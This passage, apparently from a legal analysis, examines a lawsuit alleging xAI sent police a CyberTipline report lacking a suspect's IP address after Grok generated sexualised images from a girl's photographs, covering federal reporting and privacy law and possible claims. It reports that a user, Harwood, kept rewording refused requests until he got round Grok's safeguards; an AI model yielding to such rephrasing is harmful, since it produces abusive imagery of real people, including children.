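The overall quality of xAI's reports is weak evidence about this particular one. The plaintiffs can argue that it was probably deficient because nearly all of xAI's reports were in 2025, while xAI can point to the much better reports it was making by 2026 to argue that this one was probably fine.

xAI told the Senate that it had sent more than 127,000 reports in 2026 by 22 April. Even if 95% of them contained an IP address, which would be a very good record, about 6,350 would have lacked one, and the report about Jane Doe 4 could easily have been among them. Conversely, as many as 13,500 of xAI's 2025 reports could have been actionable from the start, even though the company's overall record that year was terrible.

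An average is especially unhelpful when software writes the reports, because a software error tends to affect many reports of the same kind. xAI might have used one process to report images that Grok had produced and another to report requests that Grok had blocked. If the second process failed to attach IP addresses, every report about a blocked request would lack one, but the average across all reports could still look excellent. The relevant facts about the February report are which process created it and whether that process was working that day.

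Jane Doe 4's case is also a poor guide to how xAI usually handles reports, because victims do not end up in lawsuits at random. Someone whose abuser was arrested a week after xAI reported him has little reason to complain about the report, and a lawyer who wants to show that xAI obstructed the police will look for a case in which the police had trouble. Such a case could show that xAI failed one person, but it would reveal almost nothing about how often the company failed others.

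Similar complaints from other police forces would make it easier to judge whether this was an isolated failure. In November 2026 two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies. AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) summarises the suits as concerning Grok's ability to create sexualised images, and doesn't mention poor reports to NCMEC or unanswered requests from investigators. Unless the court filings cover those subjects, they support the plaintiffs' claims about Grok's design but not the allegation about the IP address.

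### xAI's lawsuit against a Grok user

On 14 July, a week after the plaintiffs filed their amended complaint, xAI sued a Grok user, Terry Harwood, in federal court in Texas. Harwood, 67, is from South Carolina and faces eight state charges of sexual exploitation of a minor. xAI alleges that he used two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026 to turn ordinary photographs of adults and children into sexual images, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). xAI says Grok often refused, but he kept rewording his requests until he got round the safeguards. The company wants damages, and wants Harwood to pay its costs if his alleged victims sue it.

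xAI used the complaint to present itself as a company that takes enforcement seriously. It wrote that it had "suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC in 2026", and that these had led to at least 244 arrests. The passage appears in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), which quotes the complaint at length. The numbers are xAI's own, and the company chose to publish them in a lawsuit that it had started.

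The arrests are still useful evidence for xAI. If even a fraction of the 244 began with its reports, police were often able to use what it sent them. Techdirt also reports that some people arrested for making CSAM with Grok came to the attention of police through the company's reports to NCMEC. South Carolina's attorney general announced Harwood's arrest on 9 March, less than three weeks after the last use of Grok that xAI describes. The published accounts don't settle whether an xAI report led to that arrest. If one did, the company could send police usable information at around the time it reported the stepfather.

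The number of arrests is too incomplete to show whether xAI's reports were good or unusually bad. xAI counted "at least" 244 arrests for 73,604 reports, or about one for every 300 (0.3%), far below the estimates of 5% to 7.6% that Grossman and colleagues found. But xAI often sends several reports about one person, many of its users live outside the United States, and police may take months to make an arrest and may never tell the company about it.

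In the lawsuit, xAI also alleges that Harwood "opened multiple xAI accounts using false identities", according to The Next Web, which makes the missing IP address look more important. A user who gives a false name and a disposable email address can make most of the "enhanced dataset" in Fernández's letter worthless. An IP address is harder to fake because the user doesn't enter it. If xAI's new reports in February had names and email addresses but not yet IP addresses, they would have worked well for identifying careless users but badly for identifying people who behaved as xAI says Harwood did.

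Harwood's case also raises a question about how quickly xAI acts. By xAI's account, he used Grok for about ten weeks, and it refused him on "numerous occasions". xAI may have reported him early and left his accounts open at the request of police, or it may not have noticed the pattern until February. Maruf (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that Musk promised on 6 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Harwood allegedly continued for another six weeks after that.

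The number of reports in the lawsuit is also difficult to reconcile with the one xAI gave the Senate. Fernández wrote in April that xAI had already sent more than 127,000 reports in 2026. In July the company's lawyers put the total for 2026 at 73,604, which is more than 53,000 lower, though a running total should not fall. Fernández's figure implies over 1,100 reports a day, and at that rate xAI would have sent more than 220,000 by the time it sued Harwood.

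The resubmitted reports may explain some of the difference. If xAI sent many of them in the first ten days of January, Fernández could have included them in his total for 2026, while the lawyers counted only new reports. Two resubmitted reports for each of the 28,255 users would cover the gap in April, but not the new reports that xAI must have sent between then and July. The lawyers may also have counted only reports about one kind of use, such as image generation, or xAI may have withdrawn reports that turned out to be false alarms, as Amazon did. It is also possible that one of the numbers is wrong. xAI has not explained the difference.

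Fernández's claim in the letter to Grassley that "every report submitted in 2026" had the fuller information would be less impressive if a large share of those reports were old ones that xAI had corrected. The report about Jane Doe 4 was new, and the best test of the rebuilt software is how it handled new reports in January and February, before Grassley wrote to the company.

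## What federal law required xAI to hand over

A federal statute, Section 2258A, required xAI to report the stepfather to NCMEC once it knew of an apparent crime. The company did not have to include his IP address or any of the images in the report, or answer an informal question about them afterwards, but it had to obey a valid subpoena or warrant if the police served one. Apart from that report, most disclosures of customer data to the government are covered by the Stored Communications Act.

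Both statutes apply only to certain kinds of company, and it isn't obvious that they cover an AI image generator. But Fernández told the Senate that xAI was "committed to our obligations under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A", so it makes sense to start by assuming they apply.

### Filing the report

Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, applies once a provider has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent child pornography offence. (Federal law still uses this older term for CSAM.) The provider must then report those facts to NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible" and give its own address, phone number and email address, and the name of a contact person. AI-made images of Jane Doe 4 count even though she is now an adult, because the federal definition covers images made from a person's childhood photographs.

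A company does not have to report an image just because it is on the company's servers. Section 2258A expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for illegal material. The allegation that Grok made about 7,000 images while xAI sent one report therefore doesn't prove that xAI broke the law. The plaintiffs would have to show that xAI knew about some of the other images. Courts sometimes treat a company that deliberately avoided learning something as if it had known, but the plaintiffs would need evidence that xAI did this, and Congress allowed companies not to search.

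Section 2258A doesn't define "actual knowledge", and the test is hard to apply to a company whose software does most of the checking. If a classifier flagged an image and no employee looked at it, xAI could argue that nobody at the company knew about it. But the reports that led police to the Pennsylvania suspect were automated, so xAI would struggle to explain why a software flag was enough to file those reports but the same kind of flag didn't give it knowledge of another image. Finding out whether xAI's software flagged any of the stepfather's earlier images would require checking its logs.

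The law also sets no fixed deadline. It requires companies to report "as soon as reasonably possible," which gives them little guidance on whether a day or a week is too long. Shehan told the Senate that the law does not require companies to submit "timely" information, which is slightly too strong because that phrase does set a loose deadline. Nobody has published the date in February when xAI noticed the stepfather's request or the date when it reported him.

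The plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser call the February report "mandatory", and it probably was. A provider must report an apparent offence, but may choose whether to report one that "may be planned or imminent". If Grok refused the request that prompted the report, xAI could argue that it had seen only a plan. The plaintiffs could answer that trying to make CSAM is itself a federal crime, so a refused request can still be an apparent offence. This would be easier to argue if xAI knew that Grok had already made other images for the suspect.

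Even if the law required xAI to file a report, xAI did not have to include the suspect's IP address. It had to give NCMEC its own phone number and email address, but not the suspect's. Under subsection (b), a report "may, at the sole discretion of the provider, include" information such as the IP address, the time of an upload, the images, and the complete communication with its attachments. The subsection lists the IP address twice, as a way to identify the person and as a way to locate them. Before 2018, the law said only that a report "may include" these things, which already gave providers a choice. Congress then added the words about sole discretion.

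Federal law did not require xAI to include the IP address in its report. NCMEC agrees, although it has good reason to want the addresses and wants Congress to require more detail. It explains that the law does not require platforms "to provide any specific information about the offense being reported". Grassley quoted a similar statement from NCMEC in March, and Michigan Public included one in its article about the amended complaint. Lieff Cabraser's announcement says that xAI's "mandatory report" failed to include the IP address, which a reader could reasonably take to mean that the address was compulsory.

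The plaintiffs have a better argument if the report was almost empty. A provider has to report the "facts or circumstances" that point to an offence, and its discretion over what to include can't sensibly allow it to leave them all out. Nobody could tell from a lawful photograph of a child, with no explanation, that a crime had taken place. If the February report contained only that, the plaintiffs could argue that xAI sent something to NCMEC but did not make the report that section 2258A requires. The argument fails if the report included the text of the stepfather's request or a sentence describing it, even if xAI left out the images, because Congress made those optional too.

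The penalties apply only to a provider that "knowingly and willfully fails to make a report". Congress raised them in the *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), usually called the REPORT Act:

| Provider's monthly users | First failure | Later failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million or more | up to $850,000 | up to $1,000,000 |
| Fewer than 100 million | up to $600,000 | up to $850,000 |
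| Any number, before May 2024 | up to $150,000 | up to $300,000 |

The Attorney General enforces these requirements. To fine xAI, the government would have to prove that the company knew about an apparent offence it had to report and willfully failed to report it. "Willfully" means that the company chose not to report and, usually, that it knew this was against the law. Prosecutors would find this very hard to prove for the February report, because xAI did send one and there is no separate fine for leaving out useful details. Their case would be stronger if internal records showed that employees knew about earlier images and decided not to report them.

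The REPORT Act also required companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, which had been voluntary. According to Shehan, companies' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which shows how much difference a compulsory rule can make. But Congress left subsection (b) unchanged, so including IP addresses in reports remained voluntary.

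### Answering NCMEC

If NCMEC noticed the address was missing and asked for it, xAI could legally send it or ignore the request. Section 2258A requires a company to name a contact but doesn't require that person to reply, and NCMEC has no power to compel an answer.

Privacy law would have allowed xAI to send NCMEC the IP address, the prompts and the generated images on the day NCMEC asked, without a subpoena. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, codified in the U.S. Code as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, generally bars providers from voluntarily giving customer data to the government. It has separate rules for "contents", such as messages and pictures, and for records about the customer, such as a name or an IP address. Both sets of rules have an exception for disclosures to NCMEC "in connection with a report".

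xAI had just resubmitted its reports on 28,255 users, so it would be hard for the company to argue a month later that it could not add an address to one more. Fernández also described "a continuous, collaborative feedback loop" between xAI and NCMEC. If NCMEC was among the "officials" whose requests went unanswered, xAI would not have broken the law by ignoring them, but that description would look rather generous.

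Sending information to NCMEC is also a lawful way to get it to the police. NCMEC must make each report available to at least one law enforcement agency. On 18 December 2025, two months before the report about Jane Doe 4, Congress added that this includes "all supplemental data included in the report", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. If a Wyoming detective had emailed xAI to say that the IP address was missing, the company would have had no duty to act on that informal request, but it could lawfully have sent the address to NCMEC as an addition to the report, and NCMEC could have passed it to the detective.

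### Answering the police

xAI had less freedom when it dealt with the police directly. A provider may not knowingly give a customer's records to a "governmental entity", which includes state agencies and local police departments. The exceptions allow disclosure with the customer's consent, to protect the provider's own rights or property, or in an emergency. None of them covers a detective who simply asks. Jane Doe 4's consent would not have helped either, because the customer was her stepfather.

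A provider may volunteer contents to the police if it obtained them "inadvertently" and they appear to relate to a crime, but there is no such exception for records. xAI might therefore have had more legal room to volunteer an illegal image than the IP address of the man who made it, although a company that scans for CSAM would have trouble showing that it found any inadvertently.

Section 2258A complicates this slightly by allowing a provider that has filed a report to give "information" to the police in a manner consistent with several of the exceptions for contents. The police could argue that an IP address is information. A company could reply that those exceptions don't cover records, and that the permission seems to concern what was already in the report. The law is uncertain here, so xAI could reasonably have insisted on a subpoena.

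#### What a subpoena can obtain

Investigators needed only a subpoena to get the IP address. Under the U.S. Code, a provider that receives one "shall disclose" the customer's name and address, the times and lengths of their sessions, when they joined, how they paid, and their number or identity, "including any temporarily assigned network address", which means an IP address. The subpoena can be a grand jury, trial or administrative subpoena. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge if a statute allows it.

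A lawyer for xAI could quibble with the wording, since the suspect's internet provider assigns his address and xAI only sees the address he connects from. But police routinely use subpoenas to get login addresses from websites, and detectives who met this objection could ask a court for an order instead. They would need specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to the investigation, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant. xAI could ask the judge to cancel or narrow the order if it were unusually large or burdensome, but a request for one user's IP addresses would not be.

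The leading decision for Wyoming is United States v. Perrine (2008), from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. A man told police in Pennsylvania that someone in a Yahoo chat room had shown him CSAM. Police got a court order for Yahoo's records of the account, which led to an IP address. They then got a second order for the internet provider's records of that address, which led to Steven Perrine's home in Kansas. Perrine argued that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The Tenth Circuit held that he had no constitutionally protected expectation of privacy in the subscriber information he had given to Yahoo and his internet provider.

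The Wyoming detectives needed to make the same kind of trace. Under Perrine they could do it without a warrant, and under the Stored Communications Act they could use a subpoena instead of the court orders the Pennsylvania police had used. Perrine did not give them a right to an answer without legal process, so it helps the plaintiffs only if the police served xAI with a formal demand.

A subpoena also has to identify the account, which could be difficult if, as the plaintiffs suggest, the report contained almost nothing about the user. But Section 2258A allows police to share information from a report with the provider when this would help it respond to legal process. Police could give xAI the report's number and the time of the request so that it could look up the account, though they could not send the company any illegal images.

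#### Images and prompts

Police would normally need a warrant for the images and prompts. The 1986 law requires one for contents that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less. For older contents, and for contents held by a company that stores or processes data for its customers, it also allows a subpoena or court order if the police notify the customer, though they can sometimes delay the notice. Detectives would be unlikely to want to notify a suspect who could wipe his phone. Big technology companies have also insisted on a warrant for all contents since 2010, when another federal appeals court held in United States v. Warshak that the Fourth Amendment protects stored email.

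#### Emergencies

Federal law allows, but does not require, a provider to give police both records and contents without legal process if the provider itself believes in good faith that there is an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury".

Jane Doe 4's case could have looked like such an emergency in February, though in hindsight it does not, because she was an adult and the images were synthetic. A reviewer at xAI would have seen a photograph of a girl of about 11 and a request for an image of a violent sexual assault on her, with no way of knowing that the photograph was more than a decade old. The reviewer might well have feared that the user lived with the child. If police had told xAI they shared that fear, the company could lawfully have given them the IP address within minutes. No published account mentions an emergency request, so the detectives may not have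 made one, or may already have known who the girl in the photograph was.

### xAI's rules for police requests

xAI publishes its rules for police under a newer company name, SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. It won't release private information about users without "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Each demand must identify the user and specify the information sought, and it must be "signed by a competent authority with power to issue compulsory orders". Agencies that do not use the online portal "should expect longer response times".

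These rules were online in late November 2026, and xAI may have changed some of them since the Wyoming investigation. The central rule dates from March or earlier, because *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) quoted the same phrase about subpoenas, orders and warrants that month. If the rule already applied in February, an email from a detective would not have met xAI's requirements. A request might also have gone unanswered because it arrived outside the portal or without the right signature. The rules don't explain why nobody would have written back to point this out, particularly if the detectives asked more than once.

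xAI's rules are also thinner than those of comparable companies. X's *Guidelines for law enforcement* tell police that they need a subpoena or court order for private account information and a search warrant for contents, and explain how to make an emergency request or ask X to preserve data. OpenAI (2025) likewise requires a warrant for contents but accepts a subpoena for other information, with an exception for emergencies. xAI's page doesn't match types of data to types of legal process, which Pfefferkorn calls "more ambiguous" than OpenAI's approach. It doesn't mention emergencies or preservation either.

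If read literally, xAI's promise to release information only when legal process requires it would rule out emergency disclosures that the law allows. The company may well make them anyway, but a detective in Wyoming could not have learned from the page how to request one. X, which belongs to the same corporate group, has had a procedure for these requests for years that xAI could have copied.

### What xAI had to keep

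Federal law required more of xAI on preserving data than on handing it over. Under section 2258A, a provider's completed CyberTipline report counts as a request to preserve the report's contents. The REPORT Act extended the preservation period from 90 days to a year, which gives an overloaded task force much longer to reach a report before the evidence disappears. Fernández said xAI keeps data for 12 months, which he described as "consistent with the REPORT Act", but the law already required this.

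The duty almost certainly covered the IP address even if xAI left it out of the report. A provider must also preserve "data, or other digital files" that are reasonably accessible and may provide "additional information about the reported material or person". A log of the IP addresses a reported user connected from fits that description well. Congress adopted this broad wording in 2018, replacing a narrower duty to keep images mixed in with the illegal ones. The law sets no separate period for the additional data, but it ties the duty to the report, so the natural reading is that the same one-year period applies.

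If xAI had the address in February, it should therefore have kept it until February 2027, whatever Fernández meant by "this data" in his letter. The same duty covers any generated images that xAI could easily retrieve from the account. xAI would be exempt only if it had already deleted the data, had never recorded it or could not reasonably access it. The lawsuit gives xAI another reason to keep the evidence, because parties to a civil case must preserve anything that may be relevant to the case.

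Section 2258A sets fines for failing to make a report, but there is no equivalent fine for a company that makes a report and then loses the data it was required to preserve.

The police could have guarded against losing records by sending a preservation request under the Stored Communications Act, which doesn't need a judge's approval. When a government agency makes one, the provider must take "all necessary steps" to preserve the records it holds for 90 days while police obtain legal process, and the agency can renew the request for another 90. This is the only kind of letter from a detective that xAI could not lawfully ignore, although it would only have had to save the data, not reply. Such a letter adds little for data that a CyberTipline report already protects. It is more useful when police suspect that an account holds data the report did not cover, or when a company deletes its logs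 quickly. X warns police that it may store IP logs only "for a very brief period of time".

None of the published accounts mentions a preservation request in the Wyoming case. If the detectives sent one, a dated record should show when xAI learned what they wanted.

### Whether these laws cover an AI image generator

Both statutes predate paid access to AI image generators, and both depend on the same categories. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for section 2258A defines a "provider" as either an electronic communication service, which lets users send or receive messages, or a remote computing service. The U.S. Code defines a remote computing service as one that offers the public "computer storage or processing services".

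Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the CyberTipline study with Grossman, argues that AI companies fit at least one of the categories. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data sent between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. Some courts have treated search engine queries as contents. Pfefferkorn sees no reason to treat prompts differently, and cites the surveillance-law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who reach the same conclusion from the law's legislative history.

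Investigators seem to agree that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. A federal agent who sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data cited the Act's rules for both kinds of service, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an ordinary warrant application for stored emails. The warrant that the FBI served for Grok prompts is sealed, so the law it relied on is unknown.

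The argument that Grok is a communication service is weaker than the argument that prompts are communications. Almost every business exchanges data with its customers online, and courts have not treated them all as providers. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue, which took bookings and personal details through its website, was neither kind of provider. Grok differs from JetBlue because its service is processing data. A user sends a photograph and an instruction to xAI's computers, which carry out the instruction and return the result. That is close to the plain meaning of a processing service, so the second category fits Grok better.

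It is less clear whether the Stored Communications Act protects the images Grok makes than whether it protects the prompts, because someone could argue that images produced by xAI's model are the company's own material and not a customer's communication. But the Act protects both the contents a customer sends to a processing service and those "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. Congress was thinking of businesses that sent their data to outside computers in the 1980s, but the phrase also fits an image made from an uploaded photograph well.

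That protection has a condition that AI companies may not meet. It covers contents that a company holds "solely" to provide storage or processing, and it can be lost if the company is allowed to look at them for other purposes. Many AI companies reserve the right to train new models on what their users type and upload. If xAI's terms gave it that right over the stepfather's images, a court might decide that this part of the Act did not protect them. His prompts and images might still count as messages stored by a communication service, but only if Grok also counts as one.

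None of this makes much difference to the IP address, because it is a customer record, and the ban on volunteering records to the government applies to both kinds of service without a condition about training. The outcome depends on whether xAI is a provider at all, and the answer has to be the same for both statutes. If it is, section 2258A required it to report CSAM, and the Stored Communications Act barred it from simply emailing the address to a detective. If it is not, section 2258A did not require it to report the stepfather, and the Stored Communications Act did not prevent it from helping the police.

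xAI would therefore be in a weak position if it blamed privacy law for its silence while denying that it had a duty to report. The plaintiffs have the opposite problem. If they rely on xAI's duty to report, they also have to accept the limits on what it could volunteer to the police. Fernández's letter does not bind a court, because a company can't decide by letter whether a statute covers it, but it would make a later denial embarrassing.

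### When silence would have been lawful

The table covers each kind of request that xAI might have received. It assumes that xAI is a provider, that it still had the data, and that any subpoena or warrant was valid and properly served. The last assumption matters because a subpoena from a Wyoming agency may need a court's help to bind a company in another state.

| What xAI received | What it could or had to do | Would silence have been lawful? |
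|---|---|---|
| Informal question from NCMEC | Could send the IP address, prompts and images | Yes |
| Informal request from police | Generally could not send the IP address directly, but could add it to the report through NCMEC | Yes |
| Emergency request from police | Could send records and contents if it believed in good faith that someone was in danger of death or serious injury | Yes |
| Preservation request from police | Had to keep the data for 90 days, but not disclose it | Yes, if it kept the data |
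| Subpoena for the IP address | Had to disclose it by the deadline or challenge the subpoena | No, once the deadline had passed |
| Warrant for the IP address, prompts and images | Had to disclose what the warrant covered or challenge it in court | No, once the time to comply had passed |

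## Whether the plaintiffs can recover for the missing address

Jane Doe 4 would probably struggle to win damages for the missing IP address alone. No federal law expressly lets a victim sue a company for leaving something out of a CyberTipline report, and fines for breaking the reporting law go to the government. She would have to bring another kind of claim and show that the omission caused her harm beyond what the images had already caused. The missing address may be more useful to her as evidence of what xAI knew and how little it cared.

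None of the published accounts links the address to a particular claim. Michigan Public lists the claims in the amended complaint as producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and Lieff Cabraser says the plaintiffs also want punitive damages. The original complaint in March made 13 claims, one of which relied on section 2258A to allege that xAI was negligent because it did not report suspected offences to NCMEC. If the plaintiffs kept that claim in July, Jane Doe 4's allegations fit most naturally there, but the plaintiffs would have to extend it beyond missing reports to cover the missing address.

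### Negligence and Doe v. Twitter

A claim based on breach of a statute is called negligence per se. In California, a court presumes that someone who broke a safety law was careless if the breach caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. (A court might apply Wyoming law to Jane Doe 4, but the original complaint relied on California's.)

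The closest precedent is *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the California judge. Judge Danielle Forrest wrote for a unanimous panel in the case, which two boys brought. When one of them was 13, someone he thought was a classmate obtained sexual images from them on Snapchat and blackmailed them into making more. A video later appeared on Twitter. The boy reported it and sent proof of his identity, and his mother also complained. Twitter replied that it had reviewed the posts and found no violation. Nine days after the first complaint, the Department of Homeland Security stepped in, and Twitter removed the posts and reported them to NCMEC.

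Twitter relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability as the publisher of what other people post. For each claim, the court asked whether the duty behind it would force Twitter to act as a publisher, for example by monitoring or removing posts. The claims that Twitter should have blocked the video sooner, or stopped its search tool from leading people to such material, failed because they would have. The reporting claim survived because once Twitter had looked at the video and knew what it was, it could have told NCMEC without monitoring or removing anything. A claim that Twitter had made its system for reporting CSAM too hard to use also survived.

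Forrest decided only that Section 230 did not block the reporting claim, not that the boys should win it. Twitter had also argued that California does not treat negligence per se as a separate claim, and that state law allows damages for a failure to act only in limited circumstances. She left both arguments to the lower court.

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in September 2025. The boys then asked the Supreme Court to revive the federal claims they had lost, and NCMEC, Senator Josh Hawley and 17 states filed briefs. The justices declined on 18 May 2026, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026). The reporting claim could still proceed. In X Corp.'s *Brief in Opposition* (2026), lawyers for X, which absorbed Twitter, had argued that the Supreme Court had no need to intervene because the two surviving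 claims "could result in some recovery". They did not concede that X would lose. Nobody seems to have reported a ruling on either claim since.

Law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the decision in *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*. He points out that Congress told the Attorney General to enforce section 2258A, and accuses the boys of trying to "manufacture a private right of action" that the statute doesn't contain. The usual answer is that negligence law often borrows standards from statutes. For example, a pedestrian who can't sue under the traffic code can still use a driver's breach of it to prove carelessness. xAI could still argue that section 2258A is different, because Congress reserved its fines for companies that knowingly and willfully fail to report, and a negligence claim would make companies pay for honest mistakes.

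### From a late report to an incomplete one

Section 230 is unlikely to help xAI much against a claim over the missing address. A company can add a line to a report or answer a detective without monitoring or taking down anything, so Forrest's reasoning fits an incomplete report as well as a late one.

Jane Doe 4 will have difficulty identifying a duty that xAI broke. The boys in Doe v. Twitter relied on the duty in section 2258A to report "as soon as reasonably possible". The same statute leaves the inclusion of an IP address to the company's "sole discretion", so omitting it can't have been a breach. Goldman warned that Doe v. Twitter would encourage lawsuits over "any irregularities with the NCMEC filing", but Jane Doe 4 would still need to show a breach. She would have one if the report contained so little that it did not describe an apparent offence.

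She could also sue over the images xAI did not report. In Doe v. Twitter, the company had told one of the boys that it had reviewed the video, so the plaintiffs could easily allege that it knew about the content. No similar evidence has emerged about the images Grok made before February. According to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026), the amended complaint alleges that Grok produced extreme images of Jane Doe 4 and flagged nothing until the request that led to the report. This is a serious criticism of Grok's safeguards, but it also suggests that xAI did not know about the earlier images and so had no duty to report them.

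Her argument is stronger for the period after the report. CyberScoop reports that police asked xAI for the thousands of images Grok had made. If an employee read that request, xAI arguably learned then that the images existed and had to report them promptly. Failing to report them could have broken the reporting law even if the request was informal and xAI had no duty to answer the detective. If nobody opened the message, xAI would have a real defence, because the law requires actual knowledge.

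A claim of ordinary negligence doesn't depend on a statute, so Jane Doe 4 could argue that any careful company would have included the address in its report, or at least replied when the police asked for it. xAI would answer, as Twitter did, that people are rarely liable for failing to protect a stranger from someone else. She has a better reply than the boys had, because Twitter hosted a video that a criminal had made, whereas Grok made the images of her. Someone who helps create a danger can have a duty to limit it. xAI could also argue that a jury shouldn't punish a company for a choice Congress left to the company. That argument is strong for the report but weak for the police requests, because the discretion in section 2258A doesn't cover them.

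Jane Doe 4 can't enforce a police subpoena to xAI, but if the company ignored one, she could use that as evidence that it was careless.

The original complaint included a claim for "negligent undertaking", based on the rule that someone who starts to help must do so with reasonable care. The plaintiffs applied it to Grok's safeguards, but it could also cover a careless report. They would usually have to show that the careless help made things worse, perhaps because someone relied on it. That would be difficult because a poor report probably left police better off than no report would have.

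### The immunity for companies that report

Section 2258B separately protects companies when they report CSAM. It bars civil claims "arising from the performance of" a provider's reporting or preservation duties. Forrest's opinion does not mention it, so xAI could rely on the section without arguing that the Ninth Circuit was wrong.

The wording helps xAI more than it helped Twitter. A company that sends a report without an IP address is performing its duty to report, perhaps badly, but it is not obvious that a company that sends nothing for nine days is performing it. Oddly, a useless report may therefore protect a company better than no report. Congress presumably wanted companies to report without worrying that a victim or a wrongly accused user would sue them over the details.

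A company loses the immunity if it commits intentional misconduct or acts with "actual malice", for an unrelated purpose, or with "reckless disregard to a substantial risk of causing physical injury" without legal justification. Ordinary carelessness is not an exception, so xAI could probably defeat a simple negligence claim about the contents of the report even if the plaintiffs showed that it had a duty. Proof that someone at xAI deliberately left out IP addresses would help the plaintiffs, but xAI would answer that this was not misconduct because Congress allowed it to leave them out.

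The recklessness exception covers only physical injury, and the injuries Jane Doe 4 has described publicly are psychological. She could reply that the exception depends on the risk xAI ignored, not on what happened later. In February an employee could not have ruled out that the user lived with the child, so ignoring the police would have risked her safety. xAI would say that the exception requires a risk of "causing" injury, and that the user, not xAI, would have caused any injury.

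The immunity probably doesn't protect xAI if it ignored the police. Section 2258A requires companies to report and to preserve data, not to answer detectives, so ignoring a detective is not part of either duty. The plaintiffs would have a better chance if they sued over xAI's failure to answer the police rather than over its report, provided that the police sent a request xAI had to answer.

### Claims about making the images

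The plaintiffs' main federal claims concern what Grok made, and the missing address is at most supporting evidence for them. Masha's Law, 18 U.S.C. § 2255, lets victims of certain child exploitation crimes recover either their actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. Those crimes include producing, distributing and possessing CSAM, but not violating section 2258A.

The February report could still matter to this claim because those crimes require knowledge. xAI can argue that it did not know what the stepfather was doing before it reported him, but that would be harder to argue about any images Grok made for him afterward. If there were such images, the strongest evidence against xAI would be that it left his account open, and that evidence would be just as strong if the report had included his IP address.

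Jane Doe 4 also faces an obstacle that the Tennessee teenagers do not, because Masha's Law protects a person who was a victim "while a minor". She is now in her twenties, and according to the original complaint xAI gave Grok its Aurora image generator in December 2024, when she must already have been an adult. xAI could argue that nobody committed a listed crime against her as a child. She could instead sue under section 2252A(f), which the original complaint also cites and which lets anyone "aggrieved" by a CSAM offence sue, whatever their age at the time. That section doesn't offer the fixed $150,000, so she would have to prove her losses.

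The size of the fixed sum is also open to argument. In the original complaint, Lieff Cabraser describes it as $150,000 "per victim" in one paragraph and "per violation" in others. If each of the roughly 7,000 images counted as a separate violation, xAI would owe Jane Doe 4 more than $1 billion. "Per victim" is the more natural reading, because the statute offers the money as an alternative to one person's actual damages.

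Section 230 is a much more important defence here than for the missing address. It defeated the boys' claim under Masha's Law because somebody else had made and posted the video. But a company has no immunity for content it is responsible for creating "in whole or in part". The plaintiffs argue that Grok turns lawful photographs uploaded by users into something illegal. xAI could reply that Grok is a neutral tool and that the user decides what to make, which is close to its position in the lawsuit against Harwood. The X Corp. brief is unhelpful to xAI on this point because it quotes an earlier ruling that companies may lose the main protection if they "developed, even in part, the content at issue".

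The trafficking claim looks weaker. The trafficking law lets victims sue a company that knowingly benefits from taking part in a sex-trafficking venture. In Doe v. Twitter, Forrest held that the boys needed to allege "affirmative conduct" that furthered the trafficking, and that Twitter's failure to remove a video it knew about was not enough. Failing to answer the police looks similar. If Section 230 doesn't protect Grok's images, the plaintiffs could rely on a lower standard of knowledge, which requires only that xAI should have known about the trafficking. They would still have to persuade a court that making a synthetic image of someone without their participation or knowledge involves a "commercial sex act".

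The lawyers' accusation that xAI "obstructed" the police matches one part of the trafficking law, Section 1591(d), which makes it a crime to obstruct enforcement of the federal ban on sex trafficking. But the original complaint did not rely on that section. It is also doubtful that the Wyoming police were enforcing the ban, because the stepfather's reported charges were for child exploitation.

### What an earlier address would have changed

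Even if xAI had a duty to provide the address, Jane Doe 4 could recover only for harm that the missing address caused. That harm is separate from the harm Grok did by making the images.

In an invented example, a man has made 800 images by 10 February, when an AI company reports him without giving his IP address. A detective asks for the address on 17 February and gets no answer. Police identify the man another way and search his house on 20 March. Between the report and the search, he makes another 200 images and sends 70 to other people. The table shows the harm that police could have prevented if the original report had included the address.

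| When police would have searched | New images prevented | Trades prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February, treating the case as urgent | 190 | 65 |
| 3 March, after three weeks | 90 | 25 |
| 20 March, at an ordinary pace | 0 | 0 |

Providing the address on any of these dates could not have prevented the first 800 images. It might have prevented nearly all of the later ones or none, depending on how fast the police acted. The last row is realistic because police in the Pennsylvania case took five or six weeks even with usable reports. But police in Louisiana had a suspect within five hours of NCMEC's referral. Jane Doe 4 would need the Wyoming detectives to explain what they would have done with the address and when.

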